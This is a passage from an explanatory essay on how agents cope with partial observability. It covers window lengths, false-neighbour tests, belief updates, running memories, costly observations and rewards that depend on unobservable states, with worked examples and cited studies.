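| 90° | 0.866 | −0.866 | 1.732 |
| 180° | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Two readings of the same height will then often differ by 0.03, so noise could easily produce a gap of 0.030 but not one of 0.301. Both windows contain two readings, but only the longer one is much use, so a window's span matters as well as the number of readings in it.

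A longer span isn't always better, as the last row shows. If the sensor reads the height once every half-turn, the two cabins always give the same readings. Matching readings then never diverge, so a window of one reading wrongly passes the test.

### Where the false-neighbour test goes wrong

People used this test for more than thirty years without a proof of what it returns. *On the convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours algorithm* (Śpiewak, 2026) gives one for long records without noise. As before, d is how many numbers it takes to describe a state, and D is the dimension of the attractor. If the system is chaotic enough and the window has fewer than D readings, the share of false matches tends to 100% as the record grows. With more than d readings, the share tends to zero, as long as the first threshold is high enough. So the test typically stops between D and d + 1 readings.

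For Lorenz's model of convection, the test typically stops at three readings or fewer, well short of the 2d + 1 readings in Takens's theorem. A window this short may fail to distinguish some states, but only very rare ones. Śpiewak points out that when the window has more than D readings, averaging what followed the close matches gives the right prediction at almost every point.

The proof needs some assumption about chaos, because the test fails in a world where nothing moves. Every window in the record is then the same, so matching windows are never followed by different readings, and the test stops at one reading however complicated the state is. The turntable and the swing door from earlier are such worlds. More generally, the test can detect a difference between states only if that difference eventually affects the sensor's readings, however much data is recorded.

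Noise can also make matches count as false when the state is the same. Suppose a room stays at exactly 20 degrees and a thermometer makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. In a record of 10,000 readings, the closest match to a single reading is typically about 0.00002 degrees away, but the readings that follow them differ by about 0.1 degrees. The second gap is thousands of times the first, so nearly every match counts as false.

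Collecting more data makes this worse, because closer matches turn up while the noise in the next reading stays the same size. *Improving the false nearest neighbors method with graphical analysis* reports that, with noisy data, the share of false neighbours rises as the record grows.

Longer windows produce the opposite error. With six readings from the same thermometer, the closest match is typically about 0.06 degrees away. The next readings hardly ever differ by ten times that, so the first threshold alone would accept a six-reading window even though it reveals nothing that a shorter one doesn't. The second threshold prevents this, because nearly a fifth of the matches fail it. But it is less effective when errors drift slowly, because successive readings then stay close together. *Reliable Estimation of Minimum Embedding Dimension Through Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbors* (2017)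 concludes that the test wrongly indicates a definite window length for noisy and random series, and that the modifications proposed by then were still unreliable.

One precaution is to also run the test on a randomised copy of the record that preserves how strongly each reading resembles the last but follows no other rule. If the copy gives the same answer as the original, the answer probably reflects noise.

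If the Ferris wheel's sensor takes a hundred readings per degree, the window most like the present one may be from a hundredth of a degree earlier in the turn. That match is genuine, but it doesn't show whether older experience is a good guide. The software package described in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods* therefore lets the user set a minimum time between a window and its match.

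The test fails for the blinking agent. At every step its eyelids are open or closed with equal probability, independently of earlier steps, so the next readings after two identical windows differ more than half the time, however long the windows are. The agent needs a test that allows for chance.

### Predict readings held back from the record

*Optimal reconstruction of dynamical systems* (2012) shows that the false-neighbour ratio is a special case of a broader measure of prediction error. The broader measure uses several past matches and a range of future times, while the ratio uses only one match and one time step ahead. Results from a single match can be too noisy for choosing a window.

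The designer can test prediction directly by splitting the record by date, treating the earlier part as past cases, and using matches among them to predict what happened in the later part. They repeat this with longer and longer windows of inputs, and stop when adding older inputs no longer reduces the error. If the designer instead picks test cases at random from the whole record, almost every one will overlap with a past case, and the measured error will be too low.

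The blinking agent can run this test without anyone telling it the lamp's true colour. It predicts which colour it will see at the next step, and scores only the steps at which its eyes turn out to be open. With plenty of past cases, it would be right this often:

| Window (steps) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 72.5% |
| 2 | 82.6% |
| 3 | 87.2% |
| 4 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 90.2% |
| 8 | 90.8% |

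These scores are lower than the agent's accuracy about the present colour, because the lamp may switch before the next look. But they level off at the same window length, so the agent would choose about the same window. If it holds back 1,000 steps for testing, its eyes will be open for about 500 of them, and chance can move the score by a percentage point or two. The test is then precise enough to show that a window of three steps is better than two, but not that eight is better than five.

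Like Hutter's cost function, an average score gives little weight to rare disasters. If only one dark step in a thousand is at the cliff, an input that identifies the cliff perfectly will improve the agent's predictions by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the designer would leave it out. Weighting each error by the harm it would cause fixes this.

A program can also predict well for the wrong reason. Suppose it learns to drive by copying a person, and its observation includes the driver's last action. Drivers mostly do what they were doing a moment ago, so the program can predict held-back actions very well just by repeating the last one. But if it drove a car that way, it might never start to brake. *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) cites research on such "copycat shortcuts" as evidence that the value of a longer history depends on how a program learns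 to use it.

Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, compared ways of compressing an agent's estimate of the state into a short list of numbers. In their eight simulated tasks, a list that allowed the estimate to be reconstructed accurately was not necessarily a good basis for choosing actions. So if the agent has to act, the designer should also measure how well it acts with each candidate observation.

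### Look for clashing results

*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forwards, but whose best action depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it. If the robot backs up, it will sometimes find the charger and sometimes not, even though its view beforehand was exactly the same. A third test is to look for such differences in the data by comparing what happened next in past cases where the observation and the action were the same.

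In a deterministic world, if the same observation and action lead to different results even once, that proves the observation has left something out. Whitehead and Ballard built a learner that uses this idea. Aliasing had led a learner away from the best policy in their row of seven places, and their block-moving robot faced the same risk.

Before each move, the robot shifted its attention four times, which gave it up to five views of the same arrangement of blocks. It relied on the view with the highest estimated reward. If the move turned out worse than estimated, the robot reset its estimate for that view and move to zero. If a view can come from both good and bad arrangements, its estimate will eventually be too high and trigger a reset, while the estimate for an unambiguous view can converge to the correct value.

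They tested the robot on piles of four blocks, one of them green, and rewarded it for picking up the green one. Early in a typical run, the robot failed to do this within the 30 moves allowed on almost every pile. After 1,000 piles, it failed less than 5% of the time. It overcame the aliasing without memory by learning to look at the green block.

The clash test also gave many false alarms. After 1,000 piles, the value the robot assigned to its chosen view was still too high about 45% of the time in the hardest arrangements. One reason is that each arrangement's value depends on the values of those that come after it. When the robot lowers one value, the values of earlier views look too high as well, even if those views are unambiguous.

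Chance makes clashes harder to interpret, since even a perfect observation can be followed by different results. Whitehead and Ballard accept that their method would reject good views in a random world. In such a world, a designer can check whether some input outside the observation helps predict the results. Suppose the blinking agent's observation is its present reading, and it says "red" whenever it sees darkness. It will be right half the time, which could be luck. But if the designer sorts these cases by the previous reading, the agent's answer will be right 95% of the time after red and 5% of the time after green. The previous reading therefore belongs in the observation. If no recorded input helps predict the results, the cause may be chance or something the agent never recorded, and the designer can't tell which from the record.

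The clash test also can't compare two states until the agent has tried the same action in both. If 1% of steps in the dark led over an edge, someone would still have a 5% chance of taking 300 harmless steps in a row. That calculation also assumes that the next step is like the earlier ones. If all 300 were in the bedroom, they are no evidence about the cliff. Whitehead and Ballard met a mild form of this problem when they tried judging views by how much their results varied. The robot encountered some of the arrangements behind a view more often than others, so a badly ambiguous view could still seem consistent.

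### Games on a flickering screen

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) ran the closest experiment to an agent that opens and closes its eyes. In *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, they blanked the whole screen of Atari video games with probability 0.5 at each step. The agent's eyes are shut equally often.

Programs that learnt these games normally received the last four screens. Hausknecht and Stone could not identify any game, out of 49, in which the player needed information missing from those screens. With flickering, four screens may not be enough. A player has to see at least two screens to work out the ball's direction, and the chance that at least two are visible is only 69% for the last four screens, compared with 99% for the last ten.

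One experiment compared two networks that learnt from the same ten steps of history. One received the last ten screens as a stack. The other received one screen at a time and carried a recurrent memory from step to step. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the recurrent network averaged 12.1 and the network given the stack averaged −9.9.

Pong was an exception. In Beam Rider the stacked network scored 1,686 points against the recurrent network's 618, and in the other eight games the differences were not statistically significant. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrent memory had no systematic advantage over stacking. Both networks had a ten-step window, so the experiment compares two ways of using it but can't show how much the window itself helped.

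They also tested what happens when visibility changes after training. A recurrent network that had learnt Pong on a flickering screen improved as they blanked fewer screens, and played almost perfectly when they blanked none. They then took recurrent and non-recurrent networks trained on normal screens in nine games and tested them on flickering ones. Both kinds got much worse, but the recurrent network kept more of its original score at every level of flicker. An agent that will sometimes miss observations may therefore do better if some are also missing during training.

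Flickering is an easier problem than blinking in one respect. The screen went blank regardless of what was happening in the game, so a blank screen carried no information about the ball, unlike the shut eyes in the earlier flash example.

These scores are now out of date. They also depend heavily on the training set-up, since Zhu and colleagues later got only 1.6 in flickering Pong from the same kind of recurrent network. *ESCORT* (2025) reports scores for two later methods that keep several guesses about the hidden state. Given one screen at a time, with the same 50% chance of a blank, both reached about 18 in Pong. In Ms. Pacman, the newer of the two scored 3,180 and the older 2,221, compared with 1,700 to 1,900 for Hausknecht and Stone's networks.

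### What a gain from memory proves

Recent work on robots has found that many tests of memory don't require memory. *RMBench* (2026) points out that some well-known benchmarks with long tasks keep everything the robot needs in view throughout. A robot can do well on these using only what it observes at the current moment, so its score can't show whether that would be enough for other tasks.

In *RoboMME*, Dai, Fu and colleagues (2026) built 16 simulated tasks in which identical observations can call for different actions. In one, the robot watches a video of containers being placed over several coloured cubes and then swapping places, and it has to uncover the cube of a given colour. The final image can't show which container to lift. They compared 14 versions of one robot controller with different kinds of memory, and none was best on every task. Short verbal notes worked well for counting,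 while stored images were important when timing and movement mattered.

Memory can greatly improve performance on tasks that need it. *MemoAct* (2026) describes a memory module that raised an existing controller's average success on a set of such tasks from 22.1% to 60.1%. Success rose from 8.3% to 78.0% on one task but only from 50.3% to 52.3% on another. *Gated Memory Policy* (2026) found that simply giving robots a longer history lowered their performance on tasks where the present view is enough.

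Better performance with memory does not prove that the shorter observation confused different states. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking bodies and hid part of the state, such as the speeds of the joints. Networks with memory often did better with these incomplete inputs than memoryless networks did with the complete state. The complete state has no missing information for memory to recover, so the advantage must have come from something else, such as a network that was easier to train.

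A designer can first check whether the task is "memory improvable" by training the same kind of agent twice, once with less information about the state and once with more, while keeping everything else as equal as possible. In the game Battleship, for instance, one agent sees only whether its last shot hit, and another sees a chart of all its hits and misses. If the second agent does clearly better, an agent with memory has something to gain. If the two do equally well, any gain from adding memory probably has another cause. The test requires a simulator or an extra sensor, but the finished agent needs neither.

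Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, separate the two effects by building each of ten games in two versions, one that shows everything and one that hides something. Suppose that in the version that shows everything, an agent scores 0.80 without memory and 0.70 with it, and that the agent with memory scores 0.55 in the version with hidden information. The memory bias, their term for the effect of adding memory where none is needed, is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The observability gap, the loss from having to work out the state, is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15. Someone who compared only 0.80 with 0.55 would attribute the whole loss of 0.25 to the hidden information. In two of the games, larger memories tended to narrow the observability gap but worsen the memory bias.

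They also measured which past screens affected an agent's estimate of its future reward. In a game that shows everything, only the latest screen should matter. But in every game and with every kind of memory they tried, screens from throughout play had an effect. An unusual scene early on could therefore disturb the agent's choices much later. A designer can test for this by changing an old input that should make no difference and checking whether the agent still acts the same way.

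## What to do when no fixed window is enough

A short window is enough for the blinking agent because each look at the lamp soon stops being useful. In other worlds, a reading can stay decisive no matter how old it is, so any fixed window will sometimes leave it out.

### Socks in pairs

Suppose a machine drops identical socks onto a belt, one per slot and always in pairs. After a complete pair or an empty slot, the next slot is empty with probability 1/2, and otherwise a new pair begins. A packer at the end of the belt mustn't close a bag in the middle of a pair.

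If we write 1 for a sock and 0 for an empty slot, this is the *even process*, so called because 1s come only in blocks of even length. It has two states:

- In A, the last pair is complete. The next reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0 the process is still in A, and after a 1 it is in B.
- In B, a pair is half finished. The next reading is always 1, and the process returns to A.

The process enters B after half of its visits to A, so it spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B.

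Suppose the packer's window covers m readings, where m is even, and all of them are 1. Whether the process began the window in A or B, half the readings came from A, where a 1 has probability 1/2, and half from B, where a 1 is certain. The whole window therefore has probability (1/2)^(m/2) in both cases, and the process ends in the state where it began. So the odds are still 2 to 1 in favour of A, as they were before the packer looked at any readings.

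With a window of ten readings, this happens 1 time in 32. If the packer then assumes that the pair is complete, the guess is wrong a third of the time, so the packer is wrong at about 1% of all moments. With twenty readings, it happens 1 time in 1,024. Longer windows make the problem rarer but never remove it. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) finds the same pattern in predictions of the next reading, where the extra uncertainty from a finite window disappears only as the window becomes infinitely long. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* notes that no source whose next reading depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones can generate this process.

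Lengthening a window one step at a time, and stopping when a step doesn't help, also fails on the even process. When m is odd, a window of all 1s leaves A and B equally likely, and the packer makes exactly as many mistakes with eleven readings as with ten. One reading is no better than none, so a designer who followed the rule strictly would never add the first reading. It is safer to try two or three extra steps before stopping.

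The packer can solve the problem by counting the socks since the last empty slot. An even count means A and an odd count means B. The packer only has to remember whether the count is odd or even, which takes less memory than a window of two readings. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025) point out in *Agentic Information Theory* that an observer of this process knows its state only once a 0 (an empty slot) has appeared. After that, a packer who counts correctly always knows it. If the packer miscounts, the error lasts until the next empty slot, usually only a few readings later.

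*Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* (Bolander, Gierasimczuk and Occhipinti Liberman, 2021) distinguishes what an agent observes directly from what it can infer from its history. The packer relies on inference from history, because the second sock of a pair looks just like the first.

### Update a belief

The packer's count works because someone noticed that the socks come in pairs. A more general method is to keep a belief state, the probabilities that the whole history gives to the possible states, and to apply the earlier rule for updating beliefs at every step. In full, the rule is

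b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

Here b is the old belief and b′ the new one, and T and O give the probabilities of moves and readings, as before. The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the move, and multiplying by O adjusts it for the reading. The denominator, the total probability of the reading, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the blinking agent is 95% sure that the lamp is red, and its next reading is dark. The lamp switches with probability 0.05, so the predicted probability of red is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A dark reading is equally likely under either colour, so the correction leaves this figure unchanged.

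The agent can now discard the reading, because its belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the lamp's future. The belief stays the same size however long the history gets.

In the even process, the reading depends on both the old state and the new one. Crutchfield and Jurgens therefore use a separate table of probabilities for each possible reading, but the principle is the same. A packer who has just arrived gives A a probability of 2/3. This falls to 1/2 after one sock, returns to 2/3 after another, and keeps alternating until an empty slot raises it to 1. From then on, the packer is always certain of the state, and the belief gives the same information as the count.

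The drawback is that the agent needs T and O, a model of how the world works. If the lamp switches with probability 0.2 but the agent assumes 0.05, then three dark steps after seeing red it will be 86% sure of red when it should be 61% sure. A model can also rule out something that happens. If the machine drops a single sock, the packer will see an empty slot that has probability zero under the model, and Bayes' rule will require dividing by zero. In Crutchfield and Jurgens's scheme, the agent responds to an impossible reading by returning to its initial state of ignorance.

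An agent can learn a model while it tracks the state. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* with a set of guesses, each a possible sequence of hidden states from the start until now. For each guess, their program samples a model that fits the sequence, uses it to extend the guess by one step, and gives the guess more weight if it fits the new reading well. The designer still has to choose the general form of the model.

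Updating a belief exactly also requires computation over every pair of old and new states, which is easy for a lamp but infeasible for a furnished room. Choosing the best action for each belief is even harder, and no algorithm can solve that problem in every case.

### Keep a running memory

An agent without a model can still keep a running memory, a short list of numbers that it updates from their previous values, the latest reading, and perhaps the latest action. A belief state is one example, but the update needn't follow Bayes' rule.

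Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study one of the simplest, a moving average:

new memory = λ × old memory + (1 − λ) × latest reading,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and each kind of reading has its own place in the list. With λ near 1, old readings fade slowly. They prove that if λ is a fraction such as 9/10, no two different finite histories produce exactly the same memory, so in principle it loses nothing. But two histories that agree on their last m readings produce memories at most √2 × λ^m apart. To respond differently to them, the agent needs a rule that changes sharply over a tiny distance, which means a very large L in the terms used for the fuel gauge.

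The main example is a corridor with a fork at the end. A signal at the entrance shows which way to turn, and the agent must remember it until it reaches the fork. If the corridor is k steps long, a window has to cover about k readings, and learning a general rule for such windows becomes exponentially harder as k grows. With λ = (k − 1)/k, a moving average needs an L that grows only in proportion to k. In a corridor of 20 steps, λ is 0.95, and a reading 20 steps old still has 36% of the weight of a new one, compared with about a millionth if λ were 0.5.

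Eberhard and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated walk along a line of 1,001 positions. The agent had 11 possible readings, and half of those it received were random. A simple learner with a moving average had to fit 11 numbers, while one with a window of m readings had to fit 11^m. The moving average gave much better predictions. In the corridor task, an agent using the moving average also learnt more successfully than one using a stack of recent readings when the corridor was long.

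A moving average doesn't solve the sock problem, however. As a run of socks gets longer, the memory approaches a fixed value, so the memories after 20 socks and after 21 are almost identical even though the states are opposite. The gap between the memories keeps shrinking, so no finite L is enough. The agent needs a memory that flips between two values with each sock.

*An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* describes a program that can learn such a memory. The program groups short histories by what tends to follow them, then works out which group each new reading leads to. From 10,000 readings of the even process, it recovered the two states and the moves between them. It used histories of only three readings, but the resulting machine can track a run of any length.

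Recurrent neural networks, such as those that played Atari games on a flickering screen, also learn their own update rule. They can handle much richer inputs, but they usually need a lot of training, and it is hard to tell what they have remembered. Eberhard and colleagues chose to study a simple alternative because, they note, the fixed window was the only kind of memory in reinforcement learning with a well-developed theory.

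### Let the window vary

Another option is to keep the readings but look back only as far as the situation requires. The packer could look back to the last empty slot, whether that was two readings ago or forty.

*Context Discovery for Model Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Hemion, 2016) argues that nobody can fix the necessary window length beforehand, because it differs from one situation to another. In one example, two identical robots face identical doors, one leading to a kitchen and the other to a dining room. The view of the door can't show which room is behind it, but each robot's earlier movements might.

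Hemion's method builds longer stretches from shorter ones. It starts with single transitions from one reading to the next and groups those that often occur close together. It then groups the transitions between those groups in the same way, so each level covers a longer time. Hemion tested the method on a simulated robot that wandered through two types of room containing different objects and saw only the squares next to it. After 10 million steps, the robot had encountered 46 different readings, many of which occurred in both types of room. At the highest level, the method formed two groups, which corresponded to the two types of room. The experiment didn't test whether these groups helped the robot predict the results of its actions.

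Hemion also suggests that two readings belong to the same context if the agent can reliably get from one to the other by its own actions. This would help with the lit and dark views of the bedroom, since the agent can switch between them by opening and shutting its eyes.

When an agent sometimes sees the whole state, its window can start at the last time it did. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) mentions earlier work on delayed readings that combined the last observed state with the sequence of actions taken since. The agent needs nothing older if nothing else affects the world in unseen ways.

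A variable window includes the right reading but doesn't solve the shortage of precedents. An empty slot followed by ten socks and an empty slot followed by twelve both indicate A, but they don't match reading by reading. The longer the run, the fewer exact precedents the packer has, so merging windows with the same consequences still helps.

### Pay for another look

If an agent can't determine the state from memory, it may be able to look again. The packer could open the bag and count the socks. That takes time, but one look establishes the count as well as an empty slot does, and the packer can keep count from there.

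Suppose the blinking agent can choose when to open its eyes. It earns 1 at each step if it names the lamp's colour correctly and pays a fixed price for each look. If its last look was k steps ago, it is right with probability (1 + 0.9^k)/2. Its average score per step is then:

| Steps from one look to the next | Score if a look costs 0.2 | Score if a look costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
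| 2 | 0.875 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.885 | 0.785 |
| 5 | 0.870 | 0.810 |
| 10 | 0.806 | 0.776 |

The agent should look every three steps at the lower price and every five at the higher price. It should never stop looking, even if it knows exactly how the lamp works, because the lamp keeps changing. Gao and colleagues make this point by contrasting hidden states with hidden rewards. An agent that pays only to learn each action's average reward can eventually stop once its estimates are accurate enough, but one that pays to learn a changing state may have to keep paying.

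*Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (2020) sets up the problem in this way, with the agent choosing at each step both an action and whether to give up some reward for a measurement. Planning both together is hard, so in *Act-Then-Measure*, Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023) have the agent first choose an action as if all uncertainty about the state would disappear afterwards, then decide whether a measurement is worth the lost reward. They prove a limit on how much reward this simplification can lose, and their learner did better than earlier methods in several test environments.

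Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025), in *To Measure or Not*, applied the idea to a simulated field of winter wheat in the Netherlands. Each week, the agent decided how much nitrogen fertilizer to spread and which measurements to buy. Measuring soil moisture or leaf area cost about as much as 5 kilograms of wheat, soil nitrogen 20, and the weight of the plants 25. The weather and the stage of growth were free to observe. With a learned running memory, the agent came to measure at critical stages of growth, much as experts would advise. It performed worse when measurements cost more, but at realistic prices it still did better than standard practice.

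The agent's input also marked which measurements it had taken. Without these marks, the agent could have confused a missing value, which appeared as zero, with a real reading of zero.

Baja and colleagues assume that measuring doesn't affect the crop, but Gao and colleagues study cases in which measuring does harm later. For example, if a health app asks its users too often how they feel, they may stop responding to its advice. Gao and colleagues show that measuring can still be worthwhile in such cases. A true reading of the hidden state also makes learning easier. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, the experience needed grows only polynomially, whereas some problems with hidden states require exponentially more.

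### Does similarity still matter?

An agent with a perfect model and unlimited computing power could work out what to do from its belief, without consulting past cases. Real agents still rely on similarity, but they use it elsewhere.

They need it to obtain the model. To estimate that a lamp switches 5% of the time, an agent has to count past switches together, which assumes that the lamp behaved the same way each time. They also need it to learn which actions are good. Gao and colleagues' program estimates an action's value from features of the belief, so what it learns in one belief state carries over to similar ones. An agent with a moving average likewise applies what it learns with one memory to similar memories.

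Comparing beliefs has an advantage over comparing readings, because L comes from the task itself. Take any fixed plan, and let V(s) be the total reward it would earn on average from state s. From belief b it earns Σₛ b(s)V(s), so for two beliefs b and b′ the difference is at most

½ × ‖b − b′‖₁ × (largest V − smallest V).

If the totals lie between 0 and 10, a plan's value changes by at most 0.45 when confidence that the lamp is red changes from 95% to 90.5%. This holds for every plan, so the best plan's value also changes by at most 0.45, even if a different plan becomes best.

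However, similar beliefs needn't indicate similar states. Suppose the blinking agent is 50% sure of red on two unrelated occasions. The lamp has the same colour on both only half the time. If the agent is 95% sure on both, the colours match 90.5% of the time. So similar beliefs do indicate similar states when the agent is nearly certain. Otherwise, matching beliefs mean that the agent should expect the same range of outcomes, which is often all it needs to choose an action. Even this depends on the agent's model, since a wrong model can assign equal beliefs to very different situations.

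### A perfect counterfeit

All these remedies work only if some reading, past or future, can separate the states. Quine worried that a counterfeit rabbit might prompt the same agreement to "Gavagai?" as a real one. Most counterfeits can be detected by picking them up or waiting for them to eat. But whatever anyone did, now or later, a perfect counterfeit would produce every possible series of readings with the same probabilities as a real rabbit.

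The difference doesn't matter for predicting observations. Let p be the probability that the rabbit is real, and suppose that either kind would produce the next reading with probability x. The forecast for that reading is px + (1 − p)x = x, whatever p is. Once the reading arrives, Bayes' rule gives px / (px + (1 − p)x) = p, so the agent learns nothing about which kind it is. It can therefore merge the two states without making any prediction worse.

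But someone who puts out food to keep rabbits alive may care which kind is eating it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) shows how much a learner can lose when it can't observe a difference that matters. In its example, an agent has two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The agent doesn't know which is which, and it can't learn this from experience because it always gets the same reading. If both possibilities are equally likely, it can expect only 1/2 per step whatever it does. With a starting state worth 1/2 and a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 5, while an agent that knew the right action would get 9.5.

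An agent that doesn't perceive a reward may still be able to find out about it. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which the best policy is to walk to a goal with the reward monitor switched off, since the agent gets the reward whether or not it observes it. Kosoy's example is Clippy, an imaginary agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. Clippy can open a shutter to check on them, but opening it makes the machinery ruin the work. So it has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and open it only occasionally, to learn which levers work.

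Kosoy therefore proposes that rewards depend only on the *instrumental state*, her term for the probabilities of all future readings under every possible course of action. A real rabbit and a perfect counterfeit have the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward. She compares caring about the difference to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence changes nothing that anyone could observe. Caring about distant people is different, because someone could in principle check how they are.

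She also defines a distance between instrumental states in which differences count for less the longer they take to show up. With a weight of 0.9 per step, two states that give the same predictions for 19 steps are at most 0.9^20, or 0.12, apart. If the reward changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of this distance, some experiment with a bounded expected length gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average.

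This proposal rules out some concerns that seem reasonable. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. After that it receives no more readings, so whether the person lives or dies doesn't affect anything it will observe, but we would still want it to care. She notes that one could allow rewards to differ between such states, but then there is no general guarantee that an agent can learn to act well. She suggests that advice from someone else might help.

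An agent that cares about something it can never observe needs a rule for acting without evidence. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025), the agent assumes the worst. In the paper's example, one path leads to gold and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which. The agent tries the third path until it concludes that it will probably never see the result, then takes the gold.

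Assuming the worst is sensible near snakes, but an agent that assumed every rabbit was counterfeit would let the real ones starve. If it has reason to think counterfeits are rare, it would do better to keep feeding every rabbit. Assuming the worst also doesn't help with Kosoy's two actions, because both have the same worst case. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if every policy is the best one for some set of rewards that the agent can't rule out.

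Memory can sometimes preserve a distinction that no later observation would reveal. Suppose an agent watches someone put a real rabbit in the left hutch and a perfect counterfeit in the right one, and nobody else keeps a record. As long as the agent remembers this and keeps track of the rabbits, it knows which one to feed. Kosoy allows rewards to depend on the agent's history in this way, but warns that an agent that forgets the history may never be able to estimate those rewards again. An agent with a fixed window would permanently lose the distinction once that moment fell outside the window.
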